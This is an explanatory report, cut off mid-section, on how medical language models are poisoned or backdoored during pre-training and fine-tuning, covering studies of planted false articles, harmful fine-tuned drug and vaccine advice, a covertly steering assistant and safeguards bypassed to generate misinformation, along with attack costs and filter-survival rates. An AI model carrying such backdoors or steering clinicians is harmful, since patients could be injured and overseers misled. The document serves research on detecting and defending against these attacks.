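# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on medical large language models: how small training changes persist and how they are detected

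## How medical language models are trained and where they can be tampered with

A medical large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text about health. It may answer questions about drugs and diseases, summarise patient records or draft clinical notes. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who changes the training text or the weights can change the medical advice the model gives.

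Data poisoning is a deliberate change to a model's training examples. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. Both ideas are older than today's chatbots, and much of the research concerns image classifiers or general-purpose language models. In medicine, a wrong answer about a drug can injure a patient. Hospitals also usually assemble their models from parts that other people made, so the tampering can happen years earlier and far from the hospital.

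### One hospital's model, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge letters and answers staff questions about medicines. Developers usually collect text, clean it, pre-train a model on it, fine-tune the model for particular tasks and then deploy it, according to the survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict general text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained an experimental model with 13 billion weights from scratch on 260 billion tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model divides text. Much pre-training text comes from the public web. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that anyone can publish a page that may end up in a training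 set, so an attacker at this stage needs no access to the developer. The attacker cannot make sure that a web crawler collects the page or that the developer's filters keep it. But those filters mostly remove duplicates and badly formed text, so a fluent article that gives a false dose can pass through them. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, consider it impractical and far too expensive for medical experts to screen collections of this size.

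A pre-trained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers next train it on sample instructions with good answers. They often also use human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that some of these examples come from users and from public collections that accept outside submissions. Others come from contractors. Contributors and annotators can therefore tamper with the training data, though this route is narrower than the open web, and Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied its practical feasibility less.

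Training a model from scratch costs too much for most organisations, and privacy rules push many health systems towards a model that runs on their own machines. According to Goh and colleagues, developers in this position often start from an open model on a hub such as Hugging Face, a website for sharing model files. An employee of the original developer could have altered the file before its release. An outsider could also download a genuine model, change its weights and upload the result under a plausible name. This requires only an account and the skill to make the change, but it affects a hospital only if the hospital chooses the altered copy. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that hubs still lack strong records of where a file came from, cryptographic signing to prove who published it, and automated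 checks for backdoors.

Next the hospital fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, here its own clinical notes. It often uses a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of added weights trained in place of the full model. Each large table of weights *W* stays frozen, while training adjusts two thin tables, *B* and *A*. The model adds their product, *BA*, to *W*. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536 numbers against the original 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. Such an adapter takes little computing power to train and is easy to share. A hospital may also download an adapter that a stranger trained, and Aroua and colleagues describe research attacks in which one backdoored adapter spreads its behaviour to many applications as users share and combine adapters.

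An attacker can also tamper with a model through the notes used to train it. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues list people who can add or change records as part of their ordinary work, including documentation staff, clinical data analysts and research coordinators. These insiders need no access to model code or to the training machines. Building a model in-house does not remove the risk, they argue, because the same staff feed the same records into it, and an in-house team usually has fewer security specialists than a large vendor. However, a hospital's fine-tuning set is small enough to inspect, for instance by comparing each statement with a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as links between concepts.

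After deployment, an attacker can change the model by replacing its files, which requires administrator rights or a breach of the hospital's systems. An attacker can also poison the training data whenever the hospital retrains on newer notes, some of which an AI system may have drafted. A deployed model also faces prompt injection, in which a web page, an imported note or a user's message contains text that the model treats as an instruction. Unlike poisoning, prompt injection leaves the weights unchanged and stops when the text is removed. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, injected instructions are often a more pressing risk than poisoned data.

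### One drug question, changed four ways

One example is the question of whether a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, can take ibuprofen for back pain. A sound answer advises against it because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests discussing paracetamol instead.

**Data poisoning** means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker with no inside access could publish articles that call the combination safe and wait for a developer to collect them for pre-training. The next section describes an experiment in which a New York University team simulated this kind of attack with other medical topics. The planted examples do not have to contain errors. Wan and colleagues also ran "clean-label" attacks, in which every poisoned example had a correct label and the harm came from the attacker's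 choice of examples.

**Untriggered poisoning** is data poisoning that changes the answers to every question of a targeted kind, without a secret signal. An insider might rewrite the hospital's fine-tuning examples so that every answer about painkillers for patients on warfarin approves ibuprofen. If the attack works, any doctor who asks gets the bad advice, however they word the question, so an alert pharmacist has a fair chance of noticing.

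A **backdoor** is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a context. Here the insider leaves the ordinary warfarin answers correct and approves ibuprofen only in examples whose notes contain a trigger, such as an unusual heading. The model then gives sound advice when the pharmacist tests it, but dangerous advice when a note contains that heading. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, but an attacker who controls the model file can also plant one there.

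**Weight editing** changes a model's stored facts by altering its weights directly, without a poisoned dataset. For example, an attacker can download a model, find weights that strongly influence what it writes about warfarin, and adjust them until the model describes ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin. Goh and colleagues call this model poisoning and name Rank-One Model Editing as one technique. A hospital would not find the error by reading its fine-tuning data, because no record contains it.

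### How researchers measure an attack

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. If testers ask the model 200 warfarin questions with the trigger present and it approves ibuprofen in 180 of them, the attack success rate is 90%. An untouched model also makes mistakes, so the rate needs a baseline. If the original model approved ibuprofen in 10 of the same 200 cases, the attack accounts for 85 of the 90 percentage points.

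Studies define attack success differently, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and measured the share of triggered outputs that switched. In another, the backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish, and they measured how much less predictable its text became instead of reporting a success rate. Wan and colleagues counted how often a model labelled a negative comment as positive when the comment mentioned James Bond. None of these numbers measures how likely a patient is to receive harmful advice.

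An attacker also wants the model to look normal, so researchers measure accuracy on clean inputs, meaning inputs outside the attack's target. For a backdoor, these can be the same questions without the trigger. For untriggered poisoning, they have to be questions on other subjects, since the attack affects every question on the targeted subject. Souly and colleagues, however, define clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs in which the model does not switch language, so a model could score 100% while getting its facts wrong. They add a stricter test, near-trigger accuracy, which checks that a phrase similar to the trigger does not activate the backdoor.

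Studies of attacks on medical models usually use three public benchmarks to show that a tampered model still looks normal. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. MedMCQA contains more than 190,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams. In PubMedQA, the model is given the abstract of a biomedical paper and must answer a research question with yes, no or maybe.

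These benchmarks can easily miss an attack. Their questions contain no trigger, so they never activate a backdoor. Poisoning that needs no trigger is almost as hard for them to detect if its target is narrow. If two questions in a 1,000-question exam concern warfarin and painkillers, getting both wrong lowers the model's score by 0.2 percentage points, less than the ordinary variation between training runs. Goh and colleagues add that such closed-ended questions mostly test recall rather than the reasoning that clinical work requires.

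### The 2026 threat analysis

Abtahi and colleagues published the most detailed analysis of how these attacks could occur in health care in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in January 2026. They did not attack any systems themselves, but reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and used them to build eight hypothetical scenarios. The scenarios cover imaging and scheduling software as well as language models.

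| Target | Who would need access | Estimated time to detection | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology image model | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical decision-support language model | Insider who can submit training feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduling agent | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model that several hospitals train jointly | One compromised institution | Over a year | Medium |
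| AI scribe, and every model later trained on its notes | Organised group posing as patients | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ transplant allocation | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Triage of intensive care beds in a crisis | Insider with access to past crisis records | Over a year | Low |
| Commercial medical foundation model | Vendor's insider, competitor or state-backed group | Over a year | Medium |

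None of the eight scenarios is rated "high" in the confidence column. That rating requires direct support from studies relevant to health care, while "medium" means that the support comes from similar studies in other fields.

Their best-known claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a health care AI system, typically with a success rate of 60% or more, and that the number of samples matters more than their share of the dataset. They drew the range from other people's experiments, and the ones on language models were not clinical. In their evidence summary, the row on "clinical documentation and diagnosis" cites Wan and colleagues, who worked with sentiment and toxicity classification on general models. The row on "clinical decision support" gives 100 to 250 samples and cites Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023),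 which used general chatbot conversations. In that study, an attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the feedback data, some 2,100 conversations, before the backdoor reliably reached the finished chatbot. About 200 were enough to corrupt only the intermediate model that scores answers. The lower end of the range is also doubtful for pre-training, since Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250 documents but failed with 100. The figures are therefore a reasonable warning that a large dataset gives little protection by itself, but a poor guide to how many altered notes would corrupt a particular hospital's model.

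A hospital's own fine-tuning may be easier to poison than these large-dataset comparisons suggest, because one person can supply a large share of a small dataset. In the decision-support scenario, the insider adds 100 to 200 false feedback examples to a set of 1,000 to 5,000, which is between 2% and 20% of the data.

The detection times have less evidence behind them. Abtahi and colleagues derive them by expert judgement, and their article gives 6 to 12 months in the abstract, 6 to 24 months in the results, and 12 to 24 months or more in the conclusions. Nobody could have measured these times, because there is no known attack on a clinical system. The reasoning behind them is easier to assess. If a backdoored model passes validation, it will be discovered only when someone notices worse outcomes in one group of patients, a cluster of odd cases prompts an inquiry, or an insider talks.

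The paper argues that privacy law lengthens that wait. Its main example is the AI scribe, software that turns a consultation into a written note. A group of 200 to 500 people could attend real appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted histories, which the scribe would record faithfully and the health system would later use as training data. Because no single visit looks wrong, an analyst has to compare identifiable records across many patients to see the pattern. According to the paper, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) discourage this comparison. Hospitals mostly avoid such analysis for fear of breaking the rules, and joint projects between hospitals often prevent one partner from inspecting another's data.

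The claim needs qualifying because both laws allow some processing for health care operations or security. Abtahi and colleagues, who do not offer their interpretation as legal advice, describe the obstacles as operational hurdles that institutions can overcome. The argument also applies only to poison hidden in patient records. Neither law prevents a hospital from checking where a downloaded model came from or testing it with invented cases, and those checks cover much of the risk for a model that comes from a public hub.

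### The record of real incidents

Searches of news reports, the open web and PubMed up to December 2026 found no documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a clinical language model in use. Abtahi and colleagues say their scenarios are projections, not incidents. *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interview with Abtahi from Karolinska Institutet, the Swedish university where he works, also states that the analysis does not claim that health care is under attack.

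The closest real event was an experiment on public chatbots. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine, her team began spreading it in early 2024 through two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer-reviewed). The preprints were full of warnings, including a statement that the whole paper was made up. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots suggested the condition only after ruling out more common explanations. She also says that other researchers later cited it as real in a peer-reviewed journal.

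The bixonimania experiment shows how little effort it takes to get a false medical claim into a chatbot's answers. It is less clear whether the experiment poisoned any model, because many chatbots also search the web while they answer. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who put a false article about hot-dog eating on a personal website and saw leading chatbots repeat it in less than 24 hours. Despite the title, live search is a more likely explanation than training, because 24 hours is too short for retraining. Bixonimania had much longer to enter training data, but Osmanovic Thunström does not separate the effects of training from those of live search.

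OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in China that plants false data and backdoors in large AI models. It is weak evidence for medicine because it is a machine-written summary in an incident database and names no clinical system.

The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring. *SoK* (Chang, 2024), a review of health care AI security, found that research was highly unbalanced across clinical settings and types of attacker, so some kinds of attack have had little scrutiny. Users may also fail to notice or report tampering. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians worked through neurocritical care cases with an AI assistant, which in one condition had secret instructions to steer them towards harmful choices. Harmful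 decisions rose from 2% without these instructions to 49% with them. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the manipulated assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering. The researchers used instructions rather than poisoned training data, but physicians would see the same kind of text in either case.

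## Planting medical misinformation in pre-training text

The best-known experiment on this kind of attack is reported in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) at New York University. They trained language models from scratch on general text after replacing a small share of it with false medical articles. The attack used no trigger. Clinicians reviewed the models' statements about health, and the poisoned models produced more harmful ones than a model trained on the unaltered text, even at the lowest poisoning rate of one false token in every 100,000. The poisoned models still scored as well as clean ones on medical exam benchmarks.

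### Medical text in The Pile

The researchers used The Pile, a popular public collection of pre-training text that combines 22 datasets, ranging from biomedical papers and court opinions to computer code and web pages. They picked 60 medical concepts, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and counted how often each one appeared. The technology site TechSpot reports a total of over 14 million mentions, in about 4.5% of all documents. The counts varied widely, with common terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appearing most often and the names of specific medicines among the rarest, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*.

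The researchers sorted the 22 datasets by how easily an outsider could slip false text into them if someone rebuilt the collection today. They called 15 "stable" because editors, reviewers, public bodies or similar gatekeepers control what goes in. These include the two PubMed datasets, patents, European Parliament records and Wikipedia. They called the other seven "vulnerable". The main one is Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages. The rest are a second web collection filtered only by Reddit votes, GitHub, Stack Exchange, Hacker News, and two sets of user-uploaded subtitles for films and YouTube videos. The vulnerable datasets held 27.4% of the medical concept mentions, a figure that the market-intelligence company AMPLYFI (2025) repeats in its account of the study.

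Some of these labels are debatable. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and the authors concede that a false edit made just before a crawler copies the page could get through, and that vandalism of an obscure article could go unnoticed. A stable dataset can also be inaccurate. Project Gutenberg's books count as stable because nobody can tamper with works published before 1919, but their medical advice may be bad.

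The 27.4% figure probably understates how much of the text in newer collections is vulnerable. The Pile is unusually rich in biomedical papers, and its two PubMed datasets supply most of its medical mentions. Other developers rely far more on the web. Common Crawl provides 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection, and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). By the New York team's criteria, nearly everything in these three collections would be vulnerable.

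### The poisoned models

The team generated the false text with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already dated when the paper appeared. The model wrote 150,000 articles within 24 hours, 50,000 for each of the three fields. The articles imitated medical research but contradicted accepted practice. One invented study dealt with the safety of opening the skull (craniotomy) without anaesthesia. OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent this, and the authors report that getting past them took no systematic effort. They suspect that such safeguards react mainly to alarming words, which a sober-sounding article about a drug does not need.

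The team attacked ten concepts in each field, planting 5,000 articles about each concept. It planted none about the remaining ten, which served as controls.

In the main experiment, the team trained seven models with 1.3 billion weights each, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-3. One was a clean baseline, and the other six covered the three fields at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%. The supplement defines these rates as shares of all training tokens, which makes the doses much larger than if they were shares of the text on the chosen subject, as TechSpot describes them.

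Each model trained on 31.4 billion tokens, in 30,000 steps of about 1.05 million tokens each. Training ran on many processors at once, and the software occasionally gave one of them a portion of text made up of false articles. On average, 5,242 or 10,484 tokens in each step came from false articles. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each step changes the weights, stayed constant after a short warm-up so that it mattered less when a false article appeared.

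Over the whole training run, the poisoned text totaled about 157 million tokens at the 0.5% rate and 314 million at 1%. The 50,000 false articles for each field averaged 600 tokens, or about 30 million tokens in total. Training must therefore have repeated them about five times at the lower rate and ten times at the higher. A real attacker could publish copies, but developers routinely remove duplicates before training.

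In a second experiment, on vaccines alone, the team looked for the lowest poisoning rate that still had an effect, reducing it to 0.1%, 0.01% and finally 0.001%. The team also trained larger models, with 4 billion weights, for 100,000 steps on 104.7 billion tokens.

### How clinicians judged the output

Because these pre-trained models could only continue text, the researchers supplied short openings, such as a concept's name followed by "treatment" or "risks", and had the model generate at least 30 more tokens. They often replaced the name with a medical synonym, which tested whether the false claims depended on exact wording. For vaccines, they used a separate set of ten openings, several of which mentioned dangers or side effects.

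Medical experts reviewed 5,400 passages from the six poisoned models in the main experiment, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a reposted news report. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the review as blinded, meaning that reviewers did not know which model had written a passage. The study measured success by the share of passages that reviewers considered medically harmful, whether or not they repeated a particular planted claim.

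Checking a model's answers for the false claim itself is a sensible way to measure misinformation, because a model can absorb a false story without its details. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on real Facebook posts that wrongly blamed Australia's 2019–20 bushfires on more than 180 arrested arsonists. After training, the model claimed in 15 of 36 answers about the fires that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the posts' figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

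The openings affect the percentages, however. A clean model and a poisoned one both produce worse text after "vaccine dangers" than after "vaccine", so the gap between the two models matters more than either rate alone.

### Harmful output on attacked and unattacked subjects

At poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, the models wrote harmful passages more often than the baseline did. These included claims that COVID-19 vaccines or antidepressants do not work, and a recommendation to treat asthma with metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure. This recommendation is dangerous because drugs of metoprolol's class can narrow the airways.

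The harm also spread to the control concepts, which the researchers had not attacked. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a partial repost of another news report, quotes the researchers as surprised by this. Articles about one drug tend to mention related drugs and diseases, which could explain some of the spread. The models may also have learned to imitate unreliable medical writing in general. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

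Tian and Rizoiu found a similar spread in general-purpose models. They trained models on false statements about capital cities, then asked them yes-or-no questions and used a fixed rule to turn the answers into a choice among eight cities. In one model, Gemma-2-9B, the share of correct choices fell by 26.4 percentage points, while the share of choices matching the planted city rose by only 10.3 points, so most of the additional errors were other wrong cities.

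The vaccine experiment produced the figure that news reports and later papers usually repeat. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, harmful content increased by 4.8%. The physician Carew, who summarised the study for colleagues, gives a P value of 0.03836. The increase is almost certainly in percentage points, or about one extra harmful passage in every 21. If it were relative, say from 10% to 10.5%, clinicians would have had to read tens of thousands of passages from each model to obtain that P value.

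According to news reports on this experiment, more than 10% of answers were harmful at the 0.01% poisoning rate and more than 7% at 0.001%. The reports don't give the model size or the clean model's rate, so subtracting 4.8 from 7 to get a baseline would be a guess.

The P value means that, if poisoning had no effect, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence for such a widely quoted number, especially because the team tried several doses. Comparing passages from two models also gives little information about how much two clean models would differ from each other, and the main experiment could not measure that variation because it had only one clean baseline.

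A further control would have been a model trained on the same quantity of accurate machine-written articles. Tian and Rizoiu used such a control when they gave an existing model further training on false statements about the spleen. On a broad exam benchmark, the resulting model scored 8.0 points below the original but only 0.2 points below a copy trained on true statements, so nearly all the drop came from the extra training itself. The problem is smaller for Alber and colleagues, who trained every model from scratch, and machine-written style alone would hardly make a model reject vaccines. That style could still account for part of the increase, particularly on the control concepts.

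### The cost of an attack

The smallest poisoning rate, 0.001% of 104.7 billion tokens, is about 1.05 million tokens, roughly what the model processes in one of its 100,000 training steps. At an average of 600 tokens each, that is about 1,750 articles. In a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, the paper gives 2,000 articles, or about 1,500 pages, at a cost of $5. The two counts agree if the vaccine articles averaged around 525 tokens.

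The team also estimated the cost of attacking larger models. Meta trained LLaMA 2, which has 70 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens. To replace the same 0.001% of those tokens, the team estimated that an attacker would need 20 million false tokens, or 40,000 articles, at a cost of less than $100. For the largest models of the time, they put the cost below $1,000. At a quarter of a cent per article, $1,000 buys 400,000 articles, which would make up 0.001% of a collection of 20 trillion tokens.

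These estimates assume that an attacker must keep the same percentage of false articles as the collection grows. Souly and colleagues found that a roughly constant number of documents was enough in their trigger experiments. If that also held here, 2,000 articles might be enough to poison a much larger model. But false articles about vaccines compete with all the accurate ones, a problem that a rare trigger phrase mostly avoids, so a fixed percentage is the more cautious assumption for poisoning without a trigger. Alber and colleagues did not test this assumption on any model with more than 4 billion weights.

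### Getting past crawlers and filters

The $5 covers only writing the articles. Alber and colleagues mixed the articles directly into the training batches, so they did not test whether a crawler would have collected them or a developer's filters would have kept them. They argue that an attacker only has to host the text online. NYU Langone, the health system where the team works, adds that the articles could be hidden from visitors in a web page's code.

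Graf and colleagues have since estimated the odds of success for a related route, posting false comments on other people's websites. To avoid posting on live sites, they replaced existing comments in saved Common Crawl pages with planted text, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering software that the developers of Dolma 3 used.

They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. When the software converted those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments remained. Filters for layout and repetition, for English, and for general quality then removed all but 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the three shares gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data.

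An attacker who tried only pages with comments would succeed about 4% of the time. These comments averaged 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens, so matching the vaccine experiment's smallest dose would take about 21,000 surviving comments, which means posting more than half a million. Graf and colleagues consider 100,000 to a million pages feasible with automated software, but this is a much bigger operation than generating 2,000 articles for $5.

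The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, and Graf and colleagues found that the planted text did not significantly change this rate. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a separate test, about two-thirds of the planted opinions kept their meaning after rewriting, while the odd strings typical of some trigger attacks lost their effect. Ordinary-sounding misinformation may therefore survive data preparation better than a strange trigger phrase.

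These results come from one set of filters, and websites that block automated posting would lower an attacker's odds. Graf and colleagues did not test full-length articles on an attacker's own pages, the route Alber and colleagues had in mind. Such a page might pass the quality filters more easily than a page with a comment on it, but a crawler would first have to find it.

### False claims already in training data

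Training collections contain plenty of medical misinformation that nobody planted for a model to read. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched three open collections for 12 disputed or debunked claims. They took documents in which a claim's two key terms appeared close together and had GPT-4o classify each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear.

Jia and colleagues estimated that 46,000 documents in an earlier version of Dolma, which holds 2.3 trillion tokens, support a link between vaccines and autism. That is about 20 documents per billion tokens, while the smallest vaccine attack added about 19 articles per billion. The attack was therefore about as dense as a single vaccine myth already is in an ordinary collection. The comparison is rough because web documents vary greatly in length and Jia and colleagues classified at most 100 per claim,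 but it suggests that a dose of 0.001% would not stand out by its volume.

The balance between false and accurate text seems to matter more than the number of false documents. Jia and colleagues found that a model's tendency to endorse a claim followed the share of supporting documents, among those that took a side, more closely than the raw count. About 46,000 documents supported the autism claim, but they made up only 31% of those that took a side. Only about 330 supported magnet therapy for arthritis, but their share was 66%. For the claim that fluoride causes cancer, the share was 61%. The magnet and fluoride claims had the highest shares of support across the collections, and none of the three instruction-trained models with known training data denied either of them.

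This correlation rests on only 12 claims and no controlled training, so it isn't proof. If it holds more widely, an attacker would need fewer articles to mislead a model about an obscure medicine than about vaccines, because there is less accurate text to outweigh. Alber and colleagues' lowest dose, 0.001%, was for vaccines, which are widely discussed, so an even smaller dose may work for rarer subjects.

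### Small models without instruction training

The team poisoned only models that it had trained itself, all far smaller than those behind today's chatbots. It also used a single collection, a limit that Carew stresses. NYU Langone's summary of the study wrongly says that the team injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

The models also had no instruction training, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. The authors acknowledge that results might differ for models with it. They fine-tuned one poisoned model on medical questions and answers, which did not significantly reduce its harmful output, but this did not make it a full assistant.

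Graf and colleagues tested this step on small general-purpose models. They pre-trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text containing a few planted opinions, each favouring one company over a rival. For one of the three company pairs, the planted text favoured Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement that matched the planted opinion than to the same statement with the company names swapped.

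For the largest model, a poisoning rate of 0.001% raised that share from 52.5% to 63.7%. This independently supports the New York team's finding that such a small dose can change a pre-trained model. However, instruction training on clean examples removed most of the effect. Afterward, the poisoned model chose the planted company 53.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for its clean counterpart. In the smallest model, which had 65 million weights and was poisoned at a rate of 0.1%, about 40% of the effect remained. A preference between two brands differs from a dangerous belief about a drug, but the result makes it risky to assume that a finished medical assistant would show the full 4.8-point increase.

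## Fine-tuning on harmful answers or faulty reasoning

Fine-tuning usually comes after instruction training, so poison added at this stage does not go through the step that removed most of the planted opinions in Graf and colleagues' small models. It is also diluted by thousands of other examples instead of billions of tokens. Researchers have poisoned the fine-tuning of medical models without a trigger, using either harmful advice about patients or false explanations for exam answers.

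### Harmful advice about real patients

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from more than 40,000 intensive care patients at one US hospital. They had GPT-4 shorten the notes from about 4,000 tokens to 700 on average, and used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing.

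The team asked three questions about each patient: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, what the diagnosis and drug should be, and which tests to order. A language model answered each question twice, once normally and once with extra instructions to argue against the vaccine, add ibuprofen and warfarin to the drug list, or add ultrasound, X-ray, CT and MRI scans. The team then fine-tuned models on the questions without the extra instructions, paired with either the normal or the harmful answers.

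The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. They also trained LoRA adapters for six open models: Llama-3.3 70B, three sizes of Llama-2, Vicuna-13B, and PMC-Llama 13B, which specialises in medicine. For three of these models, the table shows the share of test patients who were given each recommendation.

| Model | Recommendation | Before fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
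|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | COVID-19 vaccine | 88.06% | 99.50% | 20.40% |
| GPT-4o | Ibuprofen with warfarin | 1.00% | 0.50% | 60.20% |
| GPT-4o | MRI scan | 29.85% | 45.50% | 97.01% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | COVID-19 vaccine | 99.50% | 100.00% | 12.94% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Ibuprofen with warfarin | 3.00% | 5.47% | 94.53% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | MRI scan | 36.00% | 46.77% | 98.01% |
| Llama-2 70B | COVID-19 vaccine | 7.96% | 86.57% | 2.49% |
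| Llama-2 70B | Ibuprofen with warfarin | 1.49% | 1.00% | 80.60% |
| Llama-2 70B | MRI scan | 33.83% | 18.91% | 83.58% |

Clean fine-tuning is the fairer baseline because it also changed the models' advice. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for 8% of patients before fine-tuning and for 87% after training on normal answers. Clean fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's MRI recommendations from 30% to 46%. Poisoning therefore added about 52 percentage points to reach the final 97%, rather than the 67 points measured from the original model.

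PMC-Llama's medical training did not visibly protect it from poisoning. It recommended the vaccine for 89% of patients after clean fine-tuning and for 2% after poisoned fine-tuning. The journal article lists the poisoned PMC-Llama's MRI rate as 7.06%, a misprint for the 87.06% in the preprint, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024).

The article's introduction describes backdoors, but the experiment tests poisoning without a trigger, so ordinary questions on the right subject can expose it. If a model adds ibuprofen and warfarin for 60% of patients, there is about a 99% chance that the pair will appear in at least one of five patients' drug lists. Unnecessary scans are harder to recognise because, for a single patient, either recommending or omitting a CT scan might look reasonable. GPT-4o recommended a CT scan for 75% of patients after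 clean fine-tuning and for 92% after poisoned fine-tuning.

The poisoned models could also generate justifications for their advice, such as how a vaccine might worsen a patient's existing illness. Some manipulated answers recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease, and others recommended MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful when it changes an answer that was positive at baseline. This definition suits the vaccine attack, which removes recommendations, but it suits attacks that add drugs or scans less well, so the recommendation rates in the table are easier to interpret.

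The poisoned models behaved much the same on 200 patient summaries from PMC-Patients, a collection of cases from published medical articles, so the effect was not limited to one hospital's notes. Hidden instructions given to GPT-4, without fine-tuning, had only a limited effect on its vaccine advice for these patients.

Newer models were no more resistant overall. Llama-3.3 70B was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models, and the team judged GPT-4o no more robust than GPT-4, although the results for those two were mixed. After poisoning, GPT-4o still recommended the vaccine for 20% of patients, compared with 2% for GPT-4, but it also ordered more scans. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment provides little evidence about how resistant current models are.

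### How much of the training set was poisoned

The poisoned results in the table appear to come from models trained on harmful answers alone. When the team mixed normal and harmful answers, every model made more harmful recommendations as the poisoned share rose. The effect levelled off at about 75% poisoned examples for CT scans and X-rays but kept growing for vaccines and ultrasound. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues report that MRI recommendations levelled off earlier in Llama-2 7B than in the other models. The 7-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 responded similarly, so greater size did not help. The GPT models seemed somewhat harder to poison.

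These proportions are feasible for an attacker who fine-tunes a model and uploads it for others to use, because that attacker can poison every example. This is the scenario the team had in mind. A hospital insider who can alter only a small part of the training file would get a weaker effect.

In another experiment, a smaller share of wrong answers caused broader harm. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o at OpenAI on 6,000 health questions, replacing varying shares of the correct answers with subtly wrong ones. They gave the model 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to health, and measured how often it showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Mild signs of such behavior appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong. When the model was trained on computer code instead of health advice,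 they appeared only when 75% of the code was insecure.

Training on bad medical examples can change a model's behaviour far outside medicine, so testers may also be able to detect the poisoning in non-medical tests. Yang and colleagues checked for wider damage only with medical question benchmarks, on which the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

### False explanations for exam answers

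Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, tried to damage a model's knowledge of a whole subject instead of promoting one piece of advice. They used rationale poisoning, which trains the model on examples where the rationale, the explanation that accompanies an answer, supports a wrong answer.

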